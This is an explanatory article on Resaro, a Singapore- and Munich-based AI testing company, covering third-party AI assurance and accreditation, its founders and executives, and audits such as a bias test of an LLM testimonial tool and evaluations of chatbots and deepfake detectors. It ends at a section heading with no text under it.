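# Resaro: the founding, leadership and history of a Singapore AI testing company

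## Independent AI testing and Singapore's part in it

Resaro, a company founded in Singapore, tests artificial intelligence systems for the organisations that build, buy or run them. The company describes its service as "independent, third-party assurance of mission-critical AI systems" in *Resaro*, its entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. Mission-critical systems are those whose failure would stop an organisation's essential work or endanger people. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, states that it neither vets nor endorses what it lists.

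### Assurance, and who carries it out

AI assurance means measuring and evaluating whether an AI system can be trusted for a given use, and reporting the result to the people who rely on it. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* defines it in nearly those terms, as does the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). Resaro worked on the first paper with Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. Some of the literature on AI assurance therefore comes from a firm that practises it.

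Developers, buyers and outsiders can all carry out AI assurance. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains the outsider's position using toys. A toymaker can check its own paint for heavy metals (first-party testing), a shop can check the toys before stocking them (second-party testing), and a laboratory independent of both can check them too (third-party testing). With AI, the developer usually has the fullest access to the system and the strongest wish to see it pass. The buyer knows what the system is for but often cannot see inside it. An outside tester has no product to defend but depends on the developer and buyer for access. The UK government reports that firms often withhold what testers ask for, partly to protect commercial secrets, and that access ranges from a model's inner workings to documents alone.

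Independent testing supplements the developer's own. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, which describes work for Singapore Airlines, calls internal testing "indispensable" for a baseline and describes the external tester's job as finding what internal testers missed.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include a colleague from another department, whereas the toy laboratory must have a different owner. Neither definition bars the tester from taking the developer's money, and Partnership on AI lists firms that work for a fee among the ordinary providers of assurance. The term "third-party" therefore does not specify who pays, who chooses the tests or who decides whether to publish.

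### A test, a certificate and an accreditation

Testing a system means running it on chosen inputs and recording what it does. This produces a set of measurements, good or bad.

Certification adds a formal statement that something meets stated requirements. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the international standard's definition, "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". Certifying AI is difficult because the technical standards that would supply the requirements are still unfinished.

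In accreditation, an outside body checks that a testing or certifying firm is competent within a stated scope. BSI (2025), the British standards company, announced that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, meaning how an organisation runs its AI work. BSI examines its clients' management, so in principle a client could be certified without any outsider having measured how well a particular AI model performs.

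The AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of a government agency, runs Singapore's scheme for accrediting AI testers. According to the Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). They also review its track record, finances, operations and declared line of business. Accreditation is free, lasts twelve months and covers a documented scope. The Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of the AI systems a firm tests. Resaro was among the first five firms accredited, on 14 October 2026, as Chee reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). In AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cautioned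 that accreditation does not mean a firm is fit to test every type of AI system.

GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) uses "certify" in its headline but is about accreditation. The AI Verify Foundation wrote in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) that an accreditation mechanism might eventually "ensure independence and competency". But the criteria it has since published deal with competence and solvency, and do not mention independence from clients.

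### One audit from start to finish

The Government Technology Agency of Singapore, or GovTech, built a tool named Appraiser that drafts school testimonials. It uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. A teacher enters a student's achievements and a few descriptions, the model writes a draft, the teacher corrects it and the school's heads approve it. Students need these testimonials for university and scholarship applications, so bias in the drafts could harm them.

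GovTech brought in Resaro to look for bias in LLM-generated testimonials. Resaro's own case study, published by the UK government as *Resaro's Bias Audit*, omits the agency's name, the sample size and the result on bias. The sample size and result come from GovTech's article, which Resaro republished as *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials*, so the numbers below rely on the client's account.

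The testers wanted to know whether the model would write differently about two students with the same record because their names suggested different genders or races. GovTech cited a 2003 study by Trix and Psenka, which found that recommendation letters for medical school tended to portray women as teachers and men as researchers. It also cited a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, which found gender bias in reference letters written by language models. Appraiser's users enter the student's gender, so that the pronouns are right, but not the student's race. A model can still infer both gender and race from a name.

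The team invented student profiles by combining personal attributes, records of co-curricular activities and academic results. It gave each profile one of eight names, each representing a different combination of gender and ethnic group (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian). Appraiser then produced 3,520 testimonials, or 440 per name if the team spread them evenly.

Software scored every testimonial in nine ways:

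- sentiment, or how positive the tone was;
- formality, averaged over the sentences;
- the share of adjectives in each of seven categories of gender stereotype: assertiveness, independence, instrumental competence, leadership competence, concern for others, sociability and emotional sensitivity.

A draft with twenty adjectives, three of them about leadership, would score 15 per cent for leadership competence.

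For each of the nine scores the team then ran a regression, a calculation that splits differences in a score among their possible sources. In outline:

score = baseline + effect of gender + effect of race + effects of attributes, activities and grades + unexplained remainder

The baseline was a male student with a Chinese name. The gender term was the average difference between female and male students, all else being equal, and the race terms worked the same way. The team would treat a difference as a sign of bias if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. A second run allowed gender and race to interact, so it could detect, for instance, bias against Malay girls that did not affect Malay boys or other girls.

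GovTech reported no statistically significant difference by gender or race, at the 95 per cent confidence level, in tone, formality or any of the seven adjective categories. The second run produced the same result. Most of the variation came from the content of the profiles. When the prompt mentioned that a student was competitive, for example, the draft contained more assertive adjectives. The team also read a sample of drafts and found two faults that the statistical tests were not designed to detect. A small proportion of drafts contained invented traits, and the model sometimes misinterpreted local matters, such as the purpose of Singapore's EAGLES award. Resaro suggested adding prompts to the tool to encourage teachers to supply more detail.

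GovTech concluded that Appraiser "does not produce biased testimonials", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The design suits its purpose, because if only the name and pronouns change, any systematic difference in the text must come from them. With 3,520 drafts, the test would probably have detected a large average difference on any of the nine scores. It might have missed a small one, and failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. The experiment also used only one name per group, so strictly it compared eight names. Counts of adjectives also miss some things a reader would notice, such as which achievement comes first in a draft.

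A more basic limit is that the audit used profiles made to be identical, unlike real teachers' notes. If teachers describe girls and boys differently, Appraiser will pass the difference on, and this audit could not detect it. Resaro acknowledges part of this in its case study, noting that it worked from student profiles the agency helped to supply, that real users may enter other things, and that a change of model calls for a new audit.

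GovTech later turned the method into a standing comparison of models, the *Responsible AI Bench*, which it last ran in August 2026, again with 3,520 profiles. Each model gets a disparity score, derived from the largest statistically significant effect of gender or ethnicity, and lower is better. The scores range from 0.0003 to 0.9223, with an average of 0.275. With differences this large, the clean result for the model inside Appraiser in 2024 can't be assumed to hold for a replacement, which would have to be tested again. GovTech can now run the test without an outsider. It had said after the audit that it wanted to build up its own ability to measure bias.

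### The agency, the foundation and the state investor

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the Singapore government agency for the digital economy and media. It describes its three roles as developer of the digital economy, regulator, and "Social Leveller", its term for making sure nobody is left behind. The first two affect a company like Resaro, because IMDA wants a testing industry to grow and also helps set the terms on which that industry works.

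IMDA began with self-assessment. In May 2022, according to NUS Law's *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, it and Singapore's data protection commission launched AI Verify, a voluntary framework with which companies could show that they used AI responsibly. It combined a software toolkit that tested for fairness, explainability and robustness with a checklist covering eleven principles. Companies ran it on their own premises. AI Verify handled conventional models that classify things or predict numbers, but could not yet test generative AI, which writes text or makes images. By December 2023, a presentation on the site of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023), the international standards committee for information technology, listed third-party testing "for assurance or certification" as a use of the toolkit alongside self-testing.

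IMDA announced the AI Verify Foundation on 7 June 2023, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann in *Ensuring the Responsible Use of AI* (2023). The foundation was meant to build an open-source community (people who write and share code freely) around the toolkit, offer neutral ground for work on AI testing, and promote the practice. IMDA said in its release, reproduced in full as Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), that testing technologies were "still nascent" and needed expertise from industry and research. Seven premier members were to set the foundation's direction: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium.

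Aicadium belongs to a different part of the Singapore state. Temasek, the state-owned investment company, founds businesses as well as investing in existing ones. It set up Aicadium as its AI venture, alongside others in cybersecurity, digital identity and cross-border payments (Temasek, 2023).

### Why people expected a market

In June 2023 IMDA and Aicadium published a discussion paper, *Generative AI*, on the AI Verify Foundation's site. They argued that outside evaluation can uncover flaws that insiders miss and makes claims about a system more credible. No single body could write tests for every use of generative AI, they said, so many would have to take part. In the long run they imagined something like drug safety monitoring. A year later the Foundation compared AI testing with independent checks in finance and healthcare, and called a pool of qualified outside testers "critical".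 It expected those testers to begin with the same benchmarks that developers used.

*Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, another paper by Resaro with Partnership on AI, makes the commercial argument more bluntly. Buyers cannot reliably tell whether a system will work as promised, and sellers of good systems cannot prove that theirs are better than weak ones. If that is right, both sides have a reason to pay a tester. Resaro sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Legal requirements were not going to create the demand, at least at first, since IMDA said in 2023 that Singapore did not intend to regulate AI in general.

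When the Foundation announced the accreditation programme in May 2026, it said that technical testing services "remain in short supply" and that businesses struggled to find qualified AI testing firms because nobody had clearly defined what qualified meant. The statement appears in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), published by Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB). It gives no count of firms, and the Foundation made it while launching a programme to address the shortage. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* says that too few organisations ask for independent assurance, and that testers who do get hired often cannot get access to the systems. Supply and demand can both be low in a young market, where few customers yet know how to buy testing.

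## Who founded Resaro and who has led it

Resaro was founded in 2023, according to business directories. Built In Singapore, a jobs site with company profiles, gives that year and a staff of 17. It cites no source for the year, but its profile shares several phrases with Resaro's website, so the date probably came from the company.

Two companies use the Resaro name, according to its *Terms of Use*. Resaro Europe GmbH, a limited company in Munich, runs the website for visitors in the European Economic Area, and Resaro Pte. Ltd., a private company in Singapore, runs it for everyone else. The terms give no registration date for either company and do not state whether one owns the other. Singapore's company register would show when the Singapore company was registered and who its first directors and shareholders were, but the open sources on Resaro do not reproduce its entry. The founding year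 of 2023 therefore comes from directories, and it could mean the year the company was registered or the year it started business.

The earliest press account of the company seems to be Techzi's *Ex-Temasek Execs Join AI Safety Startup Resaro.ai*, an undated newsletter item that reads like a summary of a longer news story. By then Resaro was offering algorithm audits, stress tests and technical assurance, and had taken part in government AI initiatives. The item describes people joining an existing company, so it doesn't show when Resaro was founded either.

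### Who counts as a founder

People use "founder" for whoever had the idea, put up the money or registered the company, and start-ups sometimes extend it to early employees. Unlike "director", it is not a legal office. It is easy to confuse the people who set up Resaro with its first known executives, or with the two people who later shared the post of chief executive.

Techzi is the only known source that names a founder. It calls Liu Feng-Yuan, formerly the Singapore government's chief data scientist, a "co-founder" and reports that April Chin and Wendy Wan joined him. Chin came from Temasek's AI company, Aicadium, and Wan from the firm Trustana. The term "co-founder" implies at least one other founder, whom Techzi does not identify.

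Chin has been Resaro's most visible executive, but she may not have founded it. Techzi describes her as one of the people who joined, and her own biography does not call her a founder. SICW's *Speaker*, a page from the Singapore International Cyber Week conference, IAPP's *April Chin*, from an association of privacy professionals, and Tech Europe's *April Chin* all introduce her as Co-CEO in almost identical words. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves, so the three pages count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is weak because a biography can leave things out, but people seldom omit having founded the company they run.

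Resaro's *Our Story* describes the belief on which the company was founded and explains its name, which joins the first letters of "responsible", "safe" and "robust", but it does not name a founder. An undated online people directory lists Liu as an adviser to Resaro. He may have been a founder, as Techzi reports, and later become an adviser, or he may only ever have been an adviser whom the newsletter mistakenly called a founder.

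Techzi says Liu "started" BasisAI, his previous company, but omits his two co-founders. It could also have misreported the founding of Resaro, and the original story may have described Chin differently.

Liu probably founded Resaro with one or more people whose names are not public, and Chin and Wan were probably early executives. This account comes from one second-hand source. Nothing firmly contradicts it, and no known source calls Chin a founder, but that is not enough to settle the question. Techzi also remarked that Resaro's ties to Aicadium and Temasek were unclear, which matters more for the company's independence than for who founded it.

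### Liu Feng-Yuan and BasisAI

Liu came to AI through the civil service. The people directory lists posts at Singapore's finance and trade ministries and at its Land Transport Authority, where he was a deputy director for public transport regulation. It then lists him as directing data science and AI at the Infocomm Development Authority and at GovTech. The last two posts were probably one continuous job, because GovTech took over the authority's government technology work in a 2016 reorganisation.

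Asian Scientist's *Liu Feng-Yuan* describes Liu as the government's chief data scientist, responsible for setting up and expanding GovTech's data science and AI capabilities. Fang's *Liu Feng-Yuan on AI governance* describes this work as part of Smart Nation, Singapore's programme for using digital technology in public services and daily life. Liu therefore knew from this work how a government builds AI systems and what concerns it has about using them. The testimonial audit was for his old agency, but neither GovTech's account nor Resaro's mentions him taking part.

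In 2018 Liu founded BasisAI with Linus Lee and Silvanus Lee, and became its chief executive. In 2019 the company raised S$8.2 million from Temasek and the venture capital firm Sequoia India. This was a seed round, a start-up's first substantial funding from outside investors.

BasisAI's main product was Bedrock, a platform on which companies could deploy and monitor machine-learning models. Once a model works on a data scientist's computer, a company still has to connect it to live data, track which version is running, and notice when its results get worse because the data it learned from no longer reflects current conditions. A platform that manages these steps is also well suited to governance, since it can keep records and run checks that the company would otherwise have to remember to do by hand.

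Liu argued publicly for such software. He wrote in Asian Scientist that widespread adoption of AI depended on whether society could trust it, and he told Fang that innovation and governance should not be seen as opposites. Resaro makes much the same case today, but the two businesses differ in who does the checking. BasisAI sold tools that let developers govern their own models, which is first-party work in the terms of the toy example, while Resaro sells an outsider's examination. Anyone who had spent years selling such tools would have been well placed to see that they could not offer a judgement from someone with no stake in the model. That may be how the idea for Resaro arose, though Liu has not said so in these articles.

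Aicadium then bought BasisAI, after the 2019 seed round and before Techzi's item, which mentions the sale as a past event. Temasek had invested in BasisAI and also founded Aicadium. Liu moved to Aicadium as a vice president of business development, according to the people directory.

Aicadium's June 2023 discussion paper with IMDA showed its own interest in outside testing. If the directories have the year right, Resaro started within months of that paper, with at least two people who had worked at Aicadium. There is no evidence that the paper led to Resaro's founding, though the timing suggests a possible link.

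### April Chin and the early team in Singapore

Chin spent over a decade in Singapore's Administrative Service, the corps of generalist officers that supplies many of the government's most senior civil servants. According to her SICW biography, she worked there on policy with senior officials and company executives, and began working on responsible AI in 2019, while at BasisAI. Her task was to get businesses to adopt what the biography calls "governance-by-deployment", which seems to mean building checks into the process of deploying a model. She also led teams that turned AI governance frameworks into procedures that business and technical staff could follow.

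This is difficult because a governance framework might require a system to be "fair" but leave an engineer to decide which groups to compare, on which measure, and how large a gap is acceptable. Chin (2025), in *Opening note by April Chin, Co-CEO of Resaro*, recalled working on her first AI testing framework with data scientists and engineers five years earlier, which puts it at about 2020, during the BasisAI period. She compared the experience to the song "Let's Call the Whole Thing Off", in which two people cannot agree on how to pronounce "potato". In 2022 she spoke about the same problem at an IAPP forum, in a talk titled *Operationalising AI Governance in Organisations*.

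The biography goes from BasisAI to Resaro without mentioning Aicadium, but Techzi says she came to Resaro from Aicadium. The two accounts are compatible because Aicadium had bought BasisAI. Outside the company, she is a Futures Fellow at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy and an adviser at the Chandler Institute of Governance, both of which work with governments.

Her title changed when the company gained a second chief executive. In its announcement of the Munich office, Resaro (2025) called her "CEO (Singapore)" and her new colleague Olly Salzmann "CEO of Resaro (Germany)". Her title is Co-CEO in her opening note for a forum that Resaro held with Temasek, which Resaro (2025) dates to 26 May 2025. Later that year the company called them both Co-CEOs and said Salzmann had joined with that title. The new titles suggest that the two are jointly responsible for the whole business, while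 the old ones suggested that each was responsible for one country. Resaro does not explain in its announcements how they divide the work or who decides when they disagree.

Much less is public about the rest of the early team. Techzi names Wan's previous employer, Trustana, but does not give Wan's position at Resaro or starting date. Its headline includes Wan among the "ex-Temasek execs", but the article does not explain how Trustana is connected to Temasek.

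Miguel Fernandes was a Technical Partner at Resaro by April 2025, when he contributed to the Singapore Conference on AI. SCAI's *Miguel Fernandes* (2025) describes his work as evaluating mission-critical systems and helping to develop tools and protocols for this. That is closer to day-to-day testing than anything in Liu's or Chin's biography, but the profile does not cover his earlier career. Partners in consulting firms often own a share of the business, but it is not public whether Resaro's partners do.

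### The leaders who joined in Germany

Resaro opened its Munich office in 2025 and with it brought in three senior people, all with long careers in Germany.

Olly Salzmann came from auditing and corporate technology. According to Resaro's announcement, he had over 20 years of experience in the field, including as a partner at Deloitte Germany and as IT audit director at Siemens. IT auditors examine whether an organisation's computer systems are secure, reliable and properly controlled. His career is the closest among Resaro's leaders to the work the company sells, although checking the controls around a system is different from measuring how often an AI model gets things wrong.

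The OECD's profile *Olly Salzmann* lists him as managing director of Deloitte AI GmbH, Deloitte's German AI company, and describes experience in eDiscovery, the use of software to search large collections of documents for evidence in legal disputes. He co-founded KI Park, a Berlin-based association for AI in Germany, and has sat on its board. Resaro, where he is Co-CEO, is a member of KI Park and mentions the membership when it introduces itself.

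Salzmann also describes himself as founder and shareholder of aiterra GmbH in Rise of AI's *Oliver Salzmann*, an undated conference profile. Aiterra is building data centres to rent out computing power for AI. Such a firm does not compete with a testing company, but it could serve organisations whose systems Resaro tests. The profile does not mention any such case.

Sebastian Hallensleben became Resaro's Chief Trust Officer after heading AI and digital trust at VDE, the German association for electrical engineering and information technology. When Resaro announced his appointment, he was chairing Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which writes European AI standards for the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission requested these standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference, companies that follow it are presumed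 to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The chair of the committee sees early on what the unfinished standards are likely to require, which is valuable knowledge for a testing company. The post also raises a possible conflict of interest, since strict standards can increase demand for testing. The chair does not control the result, because the committee works by consensus and national standards bodies vote on the drafts. Hallensleben did not hide his double role, and Partnership on AI lists him under both Resaro and CEN/CENELEC in its working group on AI assurance. According to Resaro, he also co-chaired groups at the OECD.

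Stanimir Arnaudov joined later in 2025 as Chief Technology Officer. According to Resaro's account when it appointed him, he took a master's degree in nautical engineering at the Bulgarian Naval Academy, served, and then moved to Germany to study computer science at the Technical University of Munich. Early in his career he did research at the Fraunhofer Society, a German network of applied research institutes, and worked for technology start-ups, partly on distributed trust systems. At Metaio, which Apple later bought, he built core parts of its augmented-reality software, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world.

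He then worked on cars, first as a consultant with Capgemini and later at BMW, where he led teams writing safety-critical software for the 7 Series. His last job before Resaro was vice president of software engineering and AI at the defence company Rheinmetall. There he built up a department of more than 100 engineers, whose products included command-and-control platforms, the software armed forces use to direct their units.

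Carmakers and arms manufacturers have long had to show that software will behave properly before anyone relies on it, because a failure can kill people. Arnaudov brought that discipline to a company whose first known leaders had come mainly from policy and business. Resaro planned for him to lead the development of a testing platform, which it could sell to many clients, whereas its staff have to carry out a new audit for each one. His defence background suited a company moving towards military customers, but it also means that Resaro may test systems made by his former employers or colleagues.

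### Who was still in office in 2026

Chin was still Co-CEO in mid-2026. She appeared under that title on 19 May at a roundtable that Resaro held with Partnership on AI in Singapore, and was listed as Co-CEO for a Tech Europe panel on 1 June. The latest dated evidence of her colleagues' roles is from 2025.

| Person | Position at Resaro | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April Chin | Co-CEO | June 2026 |
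| Olly Salzmann | Co-CEO | 2025, when Arnaudov joined |
| Sebastian Hallensleben | Chief Trust Officer | 2025, when Arnaudov joined |
| Stanimir Arnaudov | Chief Technology Officer | 2025, on his appointment |
| Miguel Fernandes | Technical Partner | April 2025 |
| Liu Feng-Yuan | Co-founder in one source, adviser in another | None |
| Wendy Wan | Not public | None |

A gap of a year or so does not suggest that someone has left, since executives do not announce that they are staying. Resaro's homepage, *AI Testing and Continuous Validation*, announces the company's accreditation and presents its testing platform, but does not name anyone who runs the company.

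## How the company grew from 2023 to 2026

Temasek founded Resaro, according to both companies. In *Welcome address by Chia Song Hwee, Deputy CEO of Temasek*, a speech at a forum in May 2025, Chia (2025) recalled that Temasek began looking closely at AI in 2019, saw a possible demand for AI assurance and waited for the right time to offer it. A note under the speech names Temasek as the founder, and Temasek lists Resaro among the AI ventures it has set up. Techzi's account of the founding therefore needs correcting, though Liu may have been a co-founder in the sense that he got the business going.

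Resaro has changed what it sells twice since then. In 2023 and 2024 it sold advice, training and one-off evaluations from Singapore. In 2025 it opened an office in Munich and turned towards defence, and from late 2025 it increasingly sold software that customers can use to run tests themselves. These periods overlap, as Resaro had won a defence award by 2024 and was still selling evaluations in 2026.

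### Advice and one-off evaluations, 2023 to 2024

The OECD catalogue lists four Resaro services from this period: evaluating AI models before or after a company buys them, stress-testing them, advising on AI risks, and training executives and technical teams. Resaro offered the same four on its website in December 2024. The projects Resaro has described from these years were separate jobs for individual clients, and the dated case studies are all from October to December 2024.

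In one job, Resaro compared facial recognition systems for a confidential client. The systems ran "on the edge", meaning on a local device instead of a powerful server. Resaro set out to check the vendors' claims about how accurate the systems were and how well they coped with changing conditions. *Resaro's Performance and Robustness Evaluation*, which the OECD (2024) lists under 2 October 2024, describes the work.

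NIST, the US standards agency, already ran a public test of facial recognition. Resaro said it did not rely on that test because standard benchmarks assume server hardware and some vendors do not sell the algorithms they submit to NIST. Instead, it put every vendor's system through the same procedure of its own, using images chosen to simulate the client's conditions. The procedure covered presentation attacks, in which someone tries to fool the camera with, for example, a photograph or a mask. The testers also looked for the causes of missed faces and false alarms, measured how much computing power each system used, and compared performance by gender and skin colour.

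Resaro published only general findings, which an engineer could have guessed beforehand. Buyers had to trade detection speed against accuracy, and performance depended on image quality and the size of the face in the picture. Resaro gives no error rates, does not name the vendors or say how many it tested, and does not report whether the systems worked worse for any group. The case study is useful evidence of Resaro's method, but outsiders cannot use it to judge the systems or check the test. Resaro calls the result a snapshot that a major upgrade could make outdated.

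A second evaluation tested a commercial AI product for triaging chest X-rays. The OECD dates this case study to 9 December 2024 and describes the client as a healthcare organisation in Singapore that was considering the product. Resaro later described what seems to be the same project in more detail. Patients at polyclinics were waiting for a radiologist to read their X-rays, and the software was meant to move the abnormal ones to the front of the queue. Resaro compared the software with a practising radiologist on sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays flagged) and specificity (the share of normal X-rays not flagged).

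The hard part was deciding how readily the software should flag an image. Resaro published no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 100 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal, software with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent would miss 5 abnormal images and flag 180 normal ones. A more cautious setting might miss only 2 but flag 300 normal ones, and the queue would hardly get shorter. The evaluation led to a pilot at one polyclinic.

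Resaro's first known defence work also dates from 2024. Cap Vista is the venture capital arm of Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency, according to the investment directory TeaserClub. It runs an accelerator that publishes problems and invites start-ups to propose solutions. Cap Vista's *Solicitation 2024 1.0* (2024) took applications from 29 January to 28 March and scheduled the pitches and awards for 7 May. Winners could try out their proposals with Cap Vista's end users, through an experiment or a demonstration, and Cap Vista aimed to scale up whatever worked. Cap Vista does not mention a sum of money for the award.

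Resaro won the award for a way of testing deepfake detectors, according to Cap Vista's *Tech Highlights*. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. Testers can generate fakes by known methods, mix them with genuine material, and count how many fakes a detector catches and how often it raises a false alarm. They must keep making new fakes, because a detector that recognises older methods may fail on newer ones. Cap Vista's article describes a full testing platform, but it mentions the German headquarters, so it dates from 2025 or later. It is unclear how much of the platform existed when Resaro won the award.

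### Munich, the testing pilot and defence in 2025

Resaro announced at the start of 2025 that it had opened a "co-headquarters" in Munich to expand its testing work, with new leaders from German auditing and standards-setting. The office was open by 11 February, when the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao described Resaro as having offices in Singapore and Germany. The announcement does not mention Resaro Europe GmbH, so it does not show when the German company was founded.

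The newspaper was reporting on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had announced in Paris on 10 February. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA brought testing firms together with companies that had built generative AI applications, so that both could learn how to test such applications. In the translation published by Resaro (2025), Chin said the pilot would let the company take its testing to a broader market.

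Resaro tested FinMate, an assistant made by the software company Tookitaki for people who investigate money laundering. FinMate summarises cases and answers investigators' questions, so an invented transaction or an omitted one could mislead an investigation. Resaro (2025) described the work on 18 July. The testers first studied how the system was built and interviewed the people involved, to find out where its quality might fail. They then measured:

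- precision, which for a summary means how much of what it states is correct;
- recall, or how much of what it should contain is there;
- faithfulness, or whether it sticks to the source material;
- resistance to misuse.

Their data covered several languages and included records with missing or corrupted entries.

Resaro said in its article that the tests helped catch hallucinations (made-up statements) and confirmed that governance controls were "airtight". The article gives no scores for this, and a finite set of tests cannot show that controls are airtight. More interestingly, Resaro found that the same language model could pass a hallucination test in one application and fail it in another, depending on the instructions and the subject. If so, a buyer can't rely on a good result for the underlying model and has to test the finished application.

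By then Resaro was describing its business as testing "dual-use" AI, meaning AI with both civilian and military uses. On the military side, *Assuring Trustworthy Computer Vision for Rapid Counter-Drone System Testing and Deployment* (Arnaudov, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is about software that finds and tracks drones in ordinary and infrared images. A document-sharing site names NATO as the paper's publisher and dates it 19 August 2025, while Resaro's *Articles* lists it under December.

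Armed forces now collect more images than people can examine. Software can sort them, but an operator has to check what it flags, so a system with many false alarms still leaves people with too much to check. Public benchmarks often use imagery that is irrelevant to drone defence, and a custom test for every product costs too much. Arnaudov and colleagues propose that defence agencies build their own reference collections of images, measure what those collections contain, and define which targets count as hard to detect. Every product would then go through the same checks before an official decides whether to deploy it.

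The paper borrows a distinction from the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown. An official who knows that a system misses one small drone in ten at dusk can plan around it with a second sensor or more guards. Without a test, the official has to guess how often the system fails. This is a good argument for testing, but it holds only if the test images resemble what the system will meet, and an enemy has a strong incentive to make them differ. The paper proposes a framework with some examples and does not report a trial of a fielded system.

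In December 2025 Resaro announced a partnership with TUM Venture Labs, which helps people at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) start companies. Resaro plans to stress-test the AI of young defence companies early in development, when faults are cheaper to fix. The partners hope this will give the start-ups a "trust label" and make it easier for defence ministries to buy from them. They also want to contribute to NATO and EU testing rules. The announcement names no start-up that Resaro has already tested.

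Two months later, on 9 February, TUM's press office announced a larger group, the TUM Security and Defense Alliance, with Resaro Europe GmbH among its partners (Müller, 2026). TUM's *European security, defense, and technological sovereignty* also lists Airbus Defence and Space, the missile maker MBDA and the drone maker Quantum-Systems. Membership connects a small testing firm with companies whose products it might test, though TUM does not mention any contract between them.

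### From projects to software, late 2025 to 2026

The first sign of a product was a directory entry, last updated on 1 September 2025, in which IMDA (2025) described Resaro Clarity, software that makes deepfakes for testing detectors. It included more than 30 algorithms, with quarterly updates, and customers could run it on their own computers. The software was close to what Resaro had won the Cap Vista award for, but in a form the company could sell repeatedly.

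The larger change was the AI Solutions Quality Index, or ASQI (pronunciation unknown), Resaro's scheme for grading an AI system. In ragTech's *Demystifying AI Assurance* (2025), an interview published on 19 November, Chin discussed the company's recent release of ASQI and a companion program, ASQI Engineer, as open source. Anyone can therefore use and adapt them. The method works in four steps:

1. The client and the testers describe the job the system will do, who will use it and under what conditions. From this they choose a set of quality indicators, worded so that people without technical training can understand them.
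2. For each indicator they find something a computer can observe. If the indicator is data protection, a test can check whether personal data appears in the system's answers.
3. They run the tests and convert each measurement into a grade from A to E. The client decides which grade is good enough for each indicator.
4. They report the grades side by side. Resaro advises against adding them up, because a single total could hide a serious weakness behind several strengths.

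For example, a tester could put 200 questions to a chatbot, repeat them with typing errors, and count how often the substance of the answer changes. If it changes in 8 cases, the rate is 4 per cent. If the scheme gives a B for anything between 2 and 5 per cent, the chatbot gets a B. With stricter limits it would get a C, so the grade depends on somebody's judgement about where to set them, even though the measurement can be objective.

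In 2026, Resaro used the method to test a chatbot for the interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The chatbot was meant to answer citizens' questions about the ministry's yearly crime report, which is several hundred pages long. It used retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looked up relevant passages and then had a language model write an answer from them. It was due to open weeks before a state election, so a wrong or biased answer about crime could have caused real trouble. Resaro graded it on twelve indicators covering accuracy, robustness, safety, security and efficiency. The minister received a summary, while ministry staff could examine individual questions to see which ones the chatbot handled poorly. The chatbot went live, and Resaro says it has performed as expected but does not report the grades.

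A test of a legal research tool shows more clearly why several measures are better than one. Resaro used two ratios:

correctness = points in the model answer that the tool also made ÷ all points in the model answer

faithfulness = claims by the tool that its retrieved sources support ÷ all claims by the tool

If a question's model answer has five points, the tool might find a less relevant judgment and make four claims that the judgment supports, but include only one of the five points. It would then score 100 per cent for faithfulness and 20 per cent for correctness. Resaro found this kind of fault in the tool, which seldom made things up but often failed to find the best sources in its own database. The tool's engineers could then work on the search without changing the writing.

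Resaro also wants the indicators to be independent, so that a good grade on one cannot hide a bad grade on another. Reporting the grades separately prevents this, but the qualities they measure can still be related. In the legal test, Resaro measured robustness partly by checking whether answers stayed correct when it rephrased the question. Poor retrieval could therefore lower both the accuracy and robustness grades, and a reader might count one fault twice.

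These tests run on software called the Approved Intelligence Platform. According to OECD's *Resaro's Approved Intelligence Platform (AIP)*, it keeps a register of each AI project and its versions, so users can trace a result to the exact system tested. A user picks a test plan from a library or builds one. The platform then connects to the system, runs the tests and produces a scorecard for managers and a detailed report for engineers. It has modules for language models, computer vision and generating artificial test data. Developers can also build the tests into their release process, so that the tests run whenever someone changes the system.

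In December 2024, Resaro's website offered "independent, third-party testing of mission-critical AI systems" along with advice and training. By December 2026, the emphasis has moved to continuous testing and automatic quality checks for machine-learning engineers, under the headline "Evals engineers trust". These customers may be testing their own systems, which is first-party testing even if they use Resaro's tools. Resaro still sells third-party testing too. *Prove It. Ship It*, a page on its website from May 2026, describes a service in which the client supplies access and some test data, and Resaro's engineers do the testing and provide a report. On the same page, Resaro warns that internal tests do not meet the standard of independence that regulators and large clients expect. Besides being a reason to buy the service, this is a reason not to treat results from the software alone as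 independent.

### Finding buyers in Singapore and Germany

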